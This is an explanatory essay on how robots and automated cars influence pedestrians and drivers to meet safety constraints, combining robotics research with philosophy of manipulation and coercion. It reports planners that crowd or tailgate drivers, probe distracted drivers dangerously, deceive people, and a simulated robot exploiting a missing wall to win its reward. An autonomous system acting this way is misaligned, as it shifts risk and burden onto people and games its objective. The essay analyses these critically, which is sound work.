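# How autonomous systems may influence people to satisfy safety constraints: signaling, nudging, crowding and deception

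## The two ways to satisfy a constraint that involves a person

Robots and automated cars that move among people have safety constraints, which are rules their planning software must follow whatever the task. A typical constraint sets a minimum distance between the machine and the nearest person. The machine can keep that distance by moving itself or by getting the person to move. Influencing people in this way is common and often useful, but it can also be dangerous or unfair. Roboticists, lawyers and philosophers have all written about when it is acceptable.

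Take a delivery robot in a passage about two metres wide, with a rule that it must stay at least one metre from any pedestrian. If x_R is the robot's position, x_H the pedestrian's and d the required metre, the rule is:

distance(x_R, x_H) ≥ d

Suppose the two have come face to face and the gap is 0.8 metres. The robot can reverse by 0.2 metres, which changes x_R. It can also stay where it is and sound a horn so that the pedestrian steps back by 0.2 metres, which changes x_H. Either way the gap is one metre and the robot has satisfied the rule, because the formula does not distinguish between the two outcomes. A rule of this form is a joint constraint, meaning a requirement on the machine and a person together that a change by either can satisfy.

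The same is true of the more elaborate mathematics that control engineers use. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, describe safety with a function h of everyone's state, where h ≥ 0 means safe. In the passage, h is the gap minus one metre. The system stays safe if h never falls too fast as it nears zero. For two bodies on a line this comes to

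v_R + v_H ≥ −α(h)

where v_R and v_H are the speeds at which the robot and the pedestrian back away from each other, and α is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. Only the sum counts. At exactly one metre, a pedestrian who advances at half a metre per second obliges the robot to retreat at that speed, and a pedestrian who retreats at half a metre per second lets the robot advance.

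Something other than geometry therefore has to determine who moves. Cosner and colleagues split the inequality into one share for each party. An adjustable term makes one share larger and the other smaller, and they estimate this term from recordings of real driving. Drivers, for example, generally take more responsibility for the car in front than for the car behind. Such an estimate describes how people share responsibility but doesn't establish whether the split is fair.

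On real pavements, pedestrians seem to do a large share of the yielding. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week at each of two sites in Seoul walking beside commercial delivery robots. People consistently gave way and the robots rarely did. The robots prompted them with a car-horn sound or the recorded sentence used as the paper's title. This is a partial finding in a paper about field methods, but it fits what others have seen. For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) filmed about twelve hours of robot deliveries in Milton Keynes and Northampton. They concluded that people in effect grant the robots passage, mostly through small adjustments and without paying the robots much attention.

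### Why engineers do not simply forbid it

Requiring the robot to keep its distance by its own movement alone is difficult, partly because a programmer cannot separate its influence from its other actions. Anything a robot visibly does in a passage, including stopping, affects where people walk. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, note that influence runs through many interactions "whether intentional or not". For example, someone who takes their favourite bottle first leaves a companion to pick another. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, objects to the driving industry's habit of treating people as moving obstacles. When a car starts to move into the next lane, the cars in that lane slow down, and Sadigh argues that planners should account for such effects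 and use them to make driving safer.

A machine that always yields may get nowhere. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, named this failure the freezing robot problem. Once a scene becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless evasive manoeuvres. A usable path typically exists, so stopping is usually a mistake.

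*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that even perfect forecasts of where pedestrians will walk would not stop a robot from freezing in a dense crowd. Most engineers at the time blamed uncertainty and expected better forecasts to fix the problem, because a planner's forecasts grow vaguer the further ahead they reach and soon cover the whole floor. But suppose the robot knows exactly where each person will walk, and those paths stay the same whatever the robot does. Its best plan is then the route through the remaining floor space with the lowest sum of length and collision penalties. As people are added to the same room, that space shrinks and the lowest possible sum rises without limit. Uncertainty makes this worse because each person might then occupy a larger area. Even a sparse crowd can cause freezing, since a few people walking shoulder to shoulder are effectively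 a wall to such a planner, although they would part for anyone who approached.

The mistake is therefore to assume that people's paths do not depend on the robot's. People get through crowds by what Trautman and Krause call joint collision avoidance, in which everyone shifts a little to make room, so a planner that leaves this out models the crowd incorrectly.

A planner can overcorrect by expecting too much cooperation from people. Trautman rejects a planner that predicts everyone will give way to whatever path the robot takes, because it assumes the robot fully controls the crowd. Such a robot would be "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous. In his own model, the robot is one more member of the crowd, with the same tendency to make room as anyone else, and the model revises its forecast when a particular person does not yield.

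Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, with 488 six-metre runs through a university cafeteria at lunchtime. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative planner performed about as well as a human operator steering by remote control, while a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. An operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot throughout, which the team acknowledges probably affected the crowd. Patrons barely noticed the robot in its first form once the room held more than 0.3 people per square metre, so the team gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Making the robot conspicuous was itself a way of influencing people, since they could not make room for a robot they had not seen.

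A robot can sometimes avoid freezing without pedestrians having to change what they do. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts the zones where a robot is likely to get stuck or be in the way and steers it around them early, which cut the rate of freezing by more than 80 per cent in the harder scenarios tested. This works only if the robot has somewhere else to go, which it may not in a two-metre passage.

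A vehicle can also freeze because people learn how it behaves. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, point out that if a vehicle stops for every obstacle, pedestrians soon find out that they can step in front of it at any time. Better forecasts don't solve this problem, because the pedestrians have correctly predicted what the vehicle will do. Soni and Fox propose that the vehicle should sometimes decline to yield, as in the game of chicken, so that people have some reason to let it pass.

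Some engineers deliberately design robots to influence people. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes an earlier system that cleared its path by moving, speaking, drawing in its arm and touching people. Other engineers try to prevent such influence. In *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (2022), Liu, Chang and colleagues trained a robot by trial and error in a simulation, where they programmed the people to avoid one another but ignore the robot. They explain that the robot might otherwise learn an extremely aggressive policy that forces everyone to yield and still earns a high reward. The worry is reasonable because the robot gains points for progress and for arriving, and loses them for collisions and for crossing people's predicted paths, but its score doesn't account for how far people had to move out of its way.

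Li and Garcke (2026), in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*, still take the same precaution but found a related shortcut that nobody had blocked. The standard simulator has no walls, and their robot left the marked area in 19.8 per cent of its successful runs, which allowed it to go round the crowd.

The drawback of this precaution is that simulated people who never react to the robot bring back the assumption that Trautman identified as the cause of freezing. Li and Garcke's robot still reached its goal in 90.6 per cent of runs in the simulator without walls, but that simulator had only 20 people on a floor of 12 by 12 metres. This is about 0.14 people per square metre, roughly a seventh of the density in the cafeteria at its fullest. Training of this kind removes a reason for the robot to learn to push, but real people do step aside, and the training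 does not change whatever effect the robot has on them on the street.

### Four kinds of influence

If engineers cannot remove influence altogether, they need to know which kind they are using. The passage gives an example of each.

Signaling means giving a person true information about what the machine is doing or will do. For example, the robot projects an arrow on the ground along its planned path, close to the left-hand wall, and the pedestrian sees it and keeps right.

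Nudging means arranging a choice so that people tend to pick one option, while the others stay easy to take. For example, before the pedestrian arrives, the robot pulls close to the left-hand wall and waits. Most people will walk through on the wide side. Anyone who would rather let the robot go first loses only a few seconds.

In crowding, the machine makes a person give way by coming close, blocking their path or creating a risk of contact. The robot drives down the middle of the passage and keeps coming until the pedestrian backs into a doorway. Because the pedestrian keeps backing away, the gap may never fall below one metre, in which case the robot has complied with its safety rule throughout.

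Deception means giving a person a false belief about the machine or the situation to change what they do. For example, the robot announces that it is carrying urgent medicine when it is actually carrying noodles, and the pedestrian hurries out of the way.

The same movement can belong to more than one of these four categories. Suppose a robot edges towards a pedestrian, meaning that it moves slightly into contested space to see whether the pedestrian will yield. (Drivers, and Sadigh, call this nudging, but not in the sense just defined.) The robot rolls forward 20 centimetres and pauses. If it is about to continue, the movement is signaling, because it gives the pedestrian true information. It is also crowding if the pedestrian steps back because the wheels are now close to their feet. It is deception if the software would stop for anyone who stood still, and the designers chose the movement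 because it looks like the start of one that will not stop. If there is a clear, wide space to one side, the movement might only make that side the easier choice, which would be a nudge.

The robot's motion could be identical in all of these cases. They differ in what the robot will do next, what the pedestrian believes and how burdensome the pedestrian's other options are. This is a problem for engineers because their constraints mostly concern positions and speeds. Speech raises the same problem, since the Seoul robots' announcement that they are delivering is true when they are carrying a meal but would be false on an empty trip back.

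### Three questions to keep apart

Three questions apply to any kind of influence a machine uses. The first is whether it works, meaning that the person moves and the machine gets through. The second is whether it is safe if it fails, for example whether the robot can still stop or reverse before it touches a pedestrian who is looking at a phone and does not move. The third is whether the people who built and run the robot have wronged the pedestrian, even when the influence worked and nobody was hurt.

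Pandya and colleagues distinguish success from safety. A robot arm that reaches quickly for a mug may lead the person across the table to choose something else, but if that person is slow or unwilling to adapt, the two collide. The team therefore counts completed tasks and collisions separately. Neither count reflects that the person may have wanted the mug. Their simulated person changes target on inferring that the robot is reaching for the same type of object, so a robot can do well on both measures while the person goes without the mug.

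Safety and honesty do not always go together. The robot that gets through by telling a false story about medicine is safe if its software would have stopped for anyone who stood still, but its operator has still lied to the pedestrian. A robot with an accurate arrow and poor brakes misleads nobody but is dangerous to anyone who doesn't look down.

Cheon and Shin's observations in Seoul show that the influence works. At the busier of their two sites, people walked fast with their eyes ahead, often talking on the phone, and the knee-high robots frequently came close to colliding with them, so safety depended a good deal on pedestrians dodging at the last moment. It is harder to say whether anyone was wronged, and the observations don't settle it. Cheon and Shin describe the arrangement as asymmetrical, with people continually extending a courtesy that the robots rarely return. A commuter can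 extend it with one sideways step, but someone on crutches who meets a robot in a narrow passage may have to back out.

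## How a planner uses a person's reactions

To avoid both freezing and assuming that everyone will make way, a planner needs to estimate how a particular person will react to a particular action. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues developed such an estimate for an automated car interacting with one human driver in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). Their software predicts the driver's response to each plan the car might follow, then selects the plan whose predicted response is best for the car. A prediction that depends on the machine's own plan is called a conditional prediction.

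### Predicting the driver's best response

Two drivers who affect each other are playing a game in the mathematical sense. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) gives three reasons why Dragan and colleagues did not have the car solve this game. The calculation is too slow. The two drivers have different aims, so the game has many equilibria (pairs of strategies that neither driver would gain by abandoning alone), and the car cannot tell which one the other driver has in mind. People also don't seem to make everyday decisions by solving games.

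The team assumed instead that the driver takes the car's plan as fixed and chooses the best response to it. Game theorists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game, with the car as the leader.

The calculation begins with what the driver cares about. The team recorded driving in a simulator and applied inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that works backwards from behaviour to the preferences that would explain it. They wrote the preferences as a reward function, which gives each moment of driving a score:

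r_H = w · φ(x, u_R, u_H)

The state x consists of the position, heading and speed of both cars. The automated car's steering and acceleration are u_R (R for robot), and the human driver's are u_H. The features φ include speed, distance from the centre of the lane and closeness to other cars, and the weights w express how much the driver cares about each. The technique assumes that people drive well but not perfectly, so that driving with a higher total score is exponentially more likely. It then finds the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

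The planner adds up the driver's score over the next few moments to get a total, R_H. For any plan u_R, the predicted response is the driving that makes this total as high as possible:

u_H*(x, u_R) = arg max over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

The car has a total score of its own, R_R, which its designers write. The planner selects the plan that makes R_R highest once the driver has responded:

u_R* = arg max over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

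The first calculation is nested inside the second, because each plan the car considers needs its own prediction of the driver's reaction. A survey, *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), still describes this nested formulation and notes that it adds complexity. The car carries out only the first step of the chosen plan, observes what the driver does, and calculates again.

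To save time, the planner starts from one plan and improves it in small steps, guided by a derivative:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The first term is what the car gains by changing its own motion while the driver's stays the same. The second term is what the car gains through the driver. It multiplies the amount by which the driver's response shifts when the plan shifts by the value of that shift to the car. To find the shift, the team used the fact that at the driver's best response no small change in driving can raise R_H. The derivative of R_H with respect to u_H is therefore zero, and it has to stay zero when the plan changes, which gives:

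∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ [∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R]

A made-up example shows how much the second term matters. Suppose the car cuts *a* metres into the space in front of a driver, who wins back *b* metres by braking. The driver dislikes both braking and losing space, so R_H = −b² − (a − b)², and the best response is to win back half the lost space, b = a/2. The car gets two points for each metre it cuts in and loses points for closeness, so R_R = 2a − (a − b)². If the planner assumes that the driver will never brake, its best plan is to cut in by one metre. If it assumes the best response, its best plan is to cut in by four metres, because the driver will restore two of them. The planner uses the driver's dislike of braking to predict the response, but the car's score doesn't include it.

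The penalty for closeness works like a joint constraint, because either the automated car or the driver can keep the gap by braking. The car loses speed, and therefore points, when it brakes, but it loses no points when the driver brakes, unless its designers have added a penalty for inconveniencing the driver. A planner of this kind therefore tends to leave the braking to the driver when it predicts that the driver will brake.

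The same mathematics can also benefit the person. Dragan describes a robot that hands people objects, where R_R and R_H are the same function, which measures the person's comfort. People tend to take a mug in whichever way is easiest at that moment, even if they then have to twist their arm to put it on a shelf. The robot predicts this and holds the mug so that the easiest grip is also comfortable for placing it on the shelf. This is a nudge, because the person can still take the mug some other way.

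### What the planner did to drivers

The planner produced three manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a driver, who then had to slow down. It blocked two lanes so that the driver behind would take a third. At an intersection it backed up slightly, and the other driver went first.

The team told the planner what effect to produce but did not program the manoeuvres. Sadigh (2017) describes the car's score in these tests as a sum, R_control + R_affect, in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a dissertation on the same work. The first part rewards speed and penalises collisions, much as a human driver's score does. The second rewards a chosen effect on the human driver. To slow the driver down, for example, the team subtracted the square of the driver's speed from the car's score. To move the driver sideways, they rewarded the driver's position to the left or right.

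Ten people took part in the user study, eight men and two women, all with at least two years' driving experience. They used a steering wheel and pedals to drive in a simulator that showed the road from above. For comparison, they also met a car whose score contained only R_control. All three effects appeared:

- **Slowing down.** Drivers' squared speed was significantly lower when the car's score rewarded slowing them (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001).
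- **Changing lane.** Drivers went further left when the score rewarded left and further right when it rewarded right (F(2, 227) = 55.58, with p < 0.0001 for left and p < 0.001 for right).
- **Going first.** Drivers crossed the intersection ahead of the car significantly more often (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001).

F and χ² measure the size of a difference relative to chance variation. The figures of 160, 227 and 129 come from repeated runs by the same ten people, so the results are strong evidence about those ten but weaker evidence about drivers in general. The ten people's behaviour changed in the intended direction but did not match that of the simulated driver who followed the model exactly.

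The study shows that a car can influence a driver, at least in a simple simulator with one car and one driver. It can't provide much evidence about safety, because a driver who failed to brake would not have been hurt. Dragan adds that the car achieved a significantly higher reward than one that treated people as obstacles, but that reward measures only how well the car met its own objective.

Influence also appeared when the designers had not asked for it. On a poster about the work, Sadigh and colleagues contrast two cars that need to change lanes. One car's planner treats the human driver as a moving obstacle and merges behind, while the other's predicts that the driver will brake in response and merges ahead. A reward for reaching a destination quickly is enough to produce this, so removing R_affect from the score would not remove the incentive to influence people.

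Merging so close that a driver has to brake is crowding, and so is blocking two lanes. Backing up at the intersection is closer to signaling, since the movement shows that the car is giving way. The same calculation produced all three, and it doesn't distinguish between kinds of influence. In a later overview, Sadigh describes the resulting behaviour as "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer".

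### Testing drivers to find out how they will react

The first planner gave every driver the same weights w, but some drivers never let anyone in, and a driver who was attentive a minute ago may now be on the phone. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that tests drivers by taking an action that affects them and observing how they react.

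This planner keeps a belief b, which is a probability for each type of driver θ, such as 50 per cent attentive and 50 per cent distracted. After each observation it updates the belief:

b_new(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(u_H | x, u_R, θ)

A type becomes more probable if drivers of that type would have been likely to drive in the way the car has just observed. The team measured the remaining uncertainty as entropy, which is one bit when the belief is 50–50 and about 0.47 bits when it is 90–10. They then rewarded the car for reducing it:

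r_R = entropy(b) − entropy(b_new) + λ · r_goal

The term r_goal covers ordinary driving, including avoiding collisions, and λ sets its weight. The planner now favours actions that attentive and distracted drivers would react to differently. In the team's three scenarios, the car edged into the next lane, braked in front of the driver behind it, and edged into an intersection.

Eight drivers aged 21 to 26 tried this in the simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Across all runs, the software's average estimate of the probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when the driver was distracted. Its estimates were more accurate when the car tested drivers than when it only watched them. When it judged that a driver was distracted, the car returned to its own lane, braked less sharply, or stopped and backed away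 from the intersection.

These tests work because distracted drivers fail to keep a safe distance, so the most informative reaction is also the most dangerous. A car that tried this on a real motorway might brake in front of someone looking at a phone. Avoiding collisions is only one term in the car's score, so a large enough gain in information could in principle outweigh some added risk. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that safe exploration will be crucial and that they did not test whether drivers accept such probing. They also note that a defensive driver might become more aggressive in response, so the test could change the trait it was meant to measure.

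Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, combined the two 2016 papers. They found that probing also made the car more efficient, and they extended probing from driving style to drivers' intentions. Sadigh's dissertation gives an example from simulation in which the car needs to know whether the driver alongside wants to merge. The car probes by slowing down and moving aside, an offer the driver is free to ignore, and a driver who wants the space starts to take it. The driver finished merging sooner than when the car only watched, although the car's score did not reward helping.

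Robots can use the same idea away from the road. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, designed robots that steer people towards "critical decision points", which are situations where people with different goals would do different things next. The robot starts with a list of possible goals and, for each goal i, a prediction π_i of the person's next action. The team scores a situation s by how much these predictions disagree:

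M(s) = sum over all pairs of goals i, j of D(π_i, π_j)

D measures the difference between two predictions. M is high if four goals would lead to four different moves, since the person's next move will then reveal a lot about their goal, and zero if all four would lead to the same move. The robot looks several turns ahead and chooses an action that balances progress on the task against reaching a situation where the person's move will be informative.

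In one test, a person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 meals, and only the person knows which. The robot favours steps that suit many recipes, such as fetching a spoon. These steps are unlikely to be wrong, and they use up the moves that reveal little about the meal, so the person soon has to do something specific. When salad and stew are both possible, for example, the robot gathers the remaining shared ingredients and leaves the person to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan. In the other test, a game of hide-and-seek, a robot steers the hider towards places where the hider's next move will reveal their strategy.

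In both settings the robots identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods did. One of those methods in the cooking test was the 2016 information-gathering approach, which Ghose and colleagues criticise because it can lead a robot to take many wrong actions while it learns. Their own method assumes that the person's goal is on the robot's list and stays the same throughout, so it cannot represent a cook who improvises. The cook benefits from the robot's inference because the robot can help better once it knows the recipe, but the hider gets caught sooner.

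### When the driver does not follow

Probing allows for differences between drivers, but it still assumes that each driver knows the car's plan and adapts to it. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) object that this treats the human as a pure follower. (Sadigh and Dragan were on this team, so they were partly criticising their own work.) A real driver cannot see the car's plan in advance and may try to influence the car in return, for instance by speeding up to close a gap. Sadigh defended the assumption by arguing that the planner looks only a short way ahead, so the driver can guess what the car is about to do, but accepted that the model would not work well against an adversarial driver.

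Relying on a predicted reaction is dangerous because the prediction may be wrong. In the made-up example, the planner cuts in by four metres because it predicts that the driver will brake and restore two of them, which would give the car a score of 4. If the driver does not brake, the car scores −8 and the driver loses all four metres.

Fisac and colleagues divide the planning into two levels. The upper level is a game that covers the next five seconds in half-second steps, with simplified physics. The car still leads, but at each step the driver responds only to the car's current action, perhaps imperfectly. Solving the game gives each situation a value V, an estimate of how well the car can do from there. The lower level plans the next half-second in detail and adds V for the situation at the end of it.

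The team tested this in simulation, with a simulated driver on a two-lane highway. They first left out the second term of the derivative, which measures what the car gains through the driver's reaction. Their software instead repeatedly predicted the driver's path and adjusted the car's plan to it. In the made-up example, that procedure settles on a cut of two metres instead of four. When the team put the term back, the car tried to merge before it had passed the driver, and the two collided. In some other situations the term made no difference. The collision is what one would expect from the team's argument, but a few simulated scenes can't show how often such collisions would happen, and the team had added the term to a new planner instead of rerunning the old one.

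Relying too much on the driver can also make a car overly cautious. The team tried the lower level alone, with a longer horizon of two seconds, behind a driver who held a steady 24 metres per second. The car braked abruptly and stayed behind because, at every step, the planner predicted that the driver was about to accelerate as hard as possible.

The full two-level planner overtook successfully, but it first put pressure on the driver. The car began behind a slower driver in the left lane, and its score rewarded a higher speed and being in front. In the game, a driver with a faster car close behind has a reason to change lanes, so the planner placed a high value on the positions directly behind the driver and moved the car into them. Fisac and colleagues call this a "tailgating" strategy. If the driver stayed put, the car changed lanes and went round. A simpler version of the planner assumed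 that the driver would never leave the lane, so it had no reason to crowd the driver and went round without doing so.

The planner's confidence in its model of the driver also affects what the car does. An adjustable parameter sets how reliably the simulated driver acts in their own interest. The car overtook when this parameter was 1 but stayed behind when it was below 0.3, because a less predictable driver made overtaking riskier.

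Fisac and colleagues argue that solving the game does not by itself make a car aggressive. Its behaviour depends on the objective its designers choose, which can include other people's comfort and safety, or a penalty for making other vehicles manoeuvre abruptly. The made-up example supports this, since subtracting the driver's total cost from the car's score reduces the planned cut from four metres to about 1.3. The tailgating likewise came from an objective that rewarded being ahead.

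But the reply requires designers to anticipate everything that other drivers might reasonably mind and define it in terms the car can measure. A penalty for abrupt manoeuvres, for example, would miss a driver who smoothly changes lanes to get away from a car following too closely.

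## How ethics separates persuasion, manipulation and coercion

A planner like Sadigh's gives a plan the same score whether the driver moves over because they understood a signal or because they were frightened. Philosophers distinguish these kinds of influence by how they work on the person.

Suppose a porter with a loaded trolley wants a man to move out of a doorway. The porter can truthfully explain that the trolley has no brakes, which is rational persuasion because it gives the man a good reason to move. The porter can threaten to run over the man's foot, which is coercion. Or the porter can make the man feel guilty enough to move by groaning about a bad back and people who never help. Most people would call this manipulation, the usual name for influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that seems to need justification.

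Philosophers have not agreed on a more exact definition. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates the question of which influences count as manipulation from that of when and why manipulation is wrong. An answer to one limits the answers to the other. For example, if manipulation included every influence except reasoned argument and coercion, and were always wrong, then dressing smartly for a job interview would be wrong.

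### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

Manipulation can work through a person's reasoning. The man in the doorway thinks about the porter's back and decides to move. An advertisement that made people buy a drink by showing them images too brief to notice would bypass their reasoning, if such advertisements worked as well as popular stories suggest. But a definition that required manipulation to bypass reasoning completely would exclude nearly everything that people ordinarily call manipulation.

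*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) more carefully defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Lying is one way to manipulate someone, but a true statement can also do it. A doctor who wants a patient to refuse a treatment might say that 10 per cent of patients die, knowing that the patient would accept it on hearing that 90 per cent survive. The patient does not realise that the wording made the difference. On this account, coercion differs from manipulation because people who obey a threat know why they are doing so.

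Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation is hidden influence, because the target usually notices them. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use guilt openly have generally tried to hide what they were doing and failed. They would call such a person manipulative, but would say the manipulation succeeds only if the target remains unaware. This may be right about some guilt trips, but it is less convincing for a teenager who nags for a new phone. The parent knows what the teenager wants and how the nagging works, and gives in anyway.

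Other philosophers don't require manipulation to be secret, but say that it undermines reason in some way. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that even this is too strong. In one example, Jacques believes in God and has concluded after long reflection that life without God would not be worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the best available arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them through, accepts them and kills himself. James used only arguments and exploited no bias. Jacques already held the view that led him to suicide, and James did nothing to impair his ability to reason from it, even if one thinks Jacques reasoned badly because nobody should die over a metaphysical argument. James seems to be a manipulator because of his motive for offering the arguments, which was to inherit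 the money.

Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a broad form of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters for the decision. Deception is the kind of manipulation that aims at false beliefs. The account fits Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello* well, because he gives Othello false beliefs and a jealousy that the facts do not warrant. It can also cover the porter, if he ends up feeling guiltier than he should. Supporters disagree about whose standards count. Noggle uses the manipulator's own, so someone who sincerely shares the panic they spread is not manipulating anyone. Others apply an objective standard.

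The trickery account has trouble explaining manipulation by open pressure. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, gives the example of Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. Carola may be right to believe him and to worry. Mark seems to be manipulating her, yet he hasn't given her a faulty belief or emotion.

Mark's threat is easier to explain if manipulation is a kind of pressure, stronger than persuasion but weaker than coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King, who wrote an influential history of informed consent in medicine, describe a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced and could refuse, but takes the drug because refusing would be awkward. The doctor has made refusal more unpleasant without making it unreasonable. Nagging and peer pressure work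 the same way.

Iago manipulates Othello without putting pressure on him, so most writers who discuss pressure say only that it is one form of manipulation. But not all pressure is manipulative, since a toll puts pressure on drivers to take another road and hardly anyone would call it manipulation. Rudinow, who wrote one of the earliest philosophical papers on the subject, counted pressure as manipulation only when the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness in the target.

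Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers the examples but does not explain what they have in common. In a 2025 book, Noggle suggests that both cause mistakes. Trickery leads to a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure leads people to act against their own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the claim about pressure may not convince everyone. For example, a parent who gives in to pressure and buys a phone to get a quiet evening may have made a sensible decision.

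### Changing the situation instead of the mind

Most of these examples involve one person influencing another's beliefs or feelings. Robots and cars more often change the physical situation, for instance by blocking two lanes so that a driver takes the third. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) calls the first kind psychological manipulation and the second situational manipulation, and illustrates both with a case from Rudinow. Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic, but the admitting officer refuses. Smith announces that he will climb the water tower and make a scene, then does it. The police believe he is at risk of suicide, talk him down and bring him back to the clinic, which admits him. Smith manipulates the police psychologically, by deceiving them. The admitting officer knows what Smith is doing but no longer has a workable alternative to admitting him, so that manipulation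 is situational.

Philosophers disagree about whether Smith manipulated the officer in the same sense that he manipulated the police. Mills prefers to reserve the word "manipulation" for influence on a person's inner state. If Mills is right, a machine that only rearranges people's options does not manipulate them, although it might still treat them unfairly or coerce them. Influence on a person's options is also hard to separate from influence on their inner state. When Iago leaves a handkerchief where it will mislead Othello, he moves an object to change what Othello believes.

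### Manipulation as carelessness

Klenk defines manipulation as choosing a method of influence because it works, without caring whether it reveals any reasons to the other person. A persuader chooses a method because it helps the person see a reason to act. To tell the two apart, Klenk asks what the influencer would have done if the method had not revealed a reason. A persuader would have chosen a different method, while a manipulator might well have kept it.

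The account is strongest at explaining how people can manipulate others while telling the truth. Klenk describes a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment but does not care about the environment and only wants to win. The voters form reasonable beliefs and nobody presses them, so neither trickery nor pressure explains what is wrong. On Klenk's account, the problem is that the politician would have used bad arguments just as readily. The account also allows for unintended manipulation, as when someone sulks without realising they are doing it to get their way. Avoiding manipulation doesn't require much altruism on this account. A marketer who puts up a poster explaining the real benefits of a medicine need not care about the lives of everyone who reads it.

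The test is less clear than it looks. Mark's threat works only because it gives Carola a reason to eat, and if it gave her none, he would have to try something else. Read literally, then, the test doesn't count him as a manipulator, although Klenk presents the case as an obvious example of manipulation. Klenk could reply that Mark cares about the reason only as a means to an end, but the same is true of a robber, whom Klenk classifies as a coercer.

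The account may also count too much as manipulation. People dress smartly for an interview to make a good impression, whether or not their clothes reveal anything about how they will do the job. Klenk accepts that some manipulation is harmless, and gives the examples of lovers and of parents with young children. This is consistent, but it means that calling something manipulative is no longer enough to show that it is wrong.

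### Coercion and the baseline

The modern debate about coercion began with a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out a simplified version of his conditions. Under these conditions, the porter coerces the man in the doorway if the porter wants to stop him standing there and tells him what will happen if he stays, and that consequence would make staying worse for him than moving. The man must also believe the porter and move at least partly to avoid that consequence.

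If the man moves out of pity instead, the porter has not coerced him. If he stays put, most theorists would say the porter has only attempted coercion, though some count the attempt itself as coercion. Nozick's conditions do not cover shoving the man out of the way. In *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiener calls that physical coercion and contrasts it with volitional coercion, which works through the person's own choice.

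Threats are hard to tell from offers because both have the form "I will do this if you do that". "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling an expensive drug. The usual method is to compare the outcome the person likes less with a baseline, the situation they would be in without the proposal. A passer-by who refuses the robber gets hurt, which would not normally happen to someone who kept their money, so the robber has made a threat. A customer who refuses to pay a travel agent gets no holiday, which is no worse than usual, so the agent has made an offer.

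"Normally" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick showed the difference with a slave owner who beats a slave every morning for no reason. One day the owner says he will not beat the slave the next morning if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because the slave can avoid a beating he would otherwise get. It is a threat compared with what the slave is entitled to, because nobody should beat him at all. Kiener calls what usually happens the statistical baseline and what ought to happen the moral baseline.

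When the two baselines conflict, Nozick used the one the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so he faces a threat. Gorr wanted preferences to decide every case, which goes too far. Most people would prefer free electricity, but a company that cuts off customers who don't pay is not coercing them.

In his 1987 book, still the usual starting point, Alan Wertheimer added a second condition to the moral baseline. On his account, a proposal is coercive if refusing it would leave the person worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice but to give in. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the demand. Kiener points out that a person threatened with losing an arm may be justified in damaging a car, while a person threatened with having their flowers trampled would not be justified in killing anyone.

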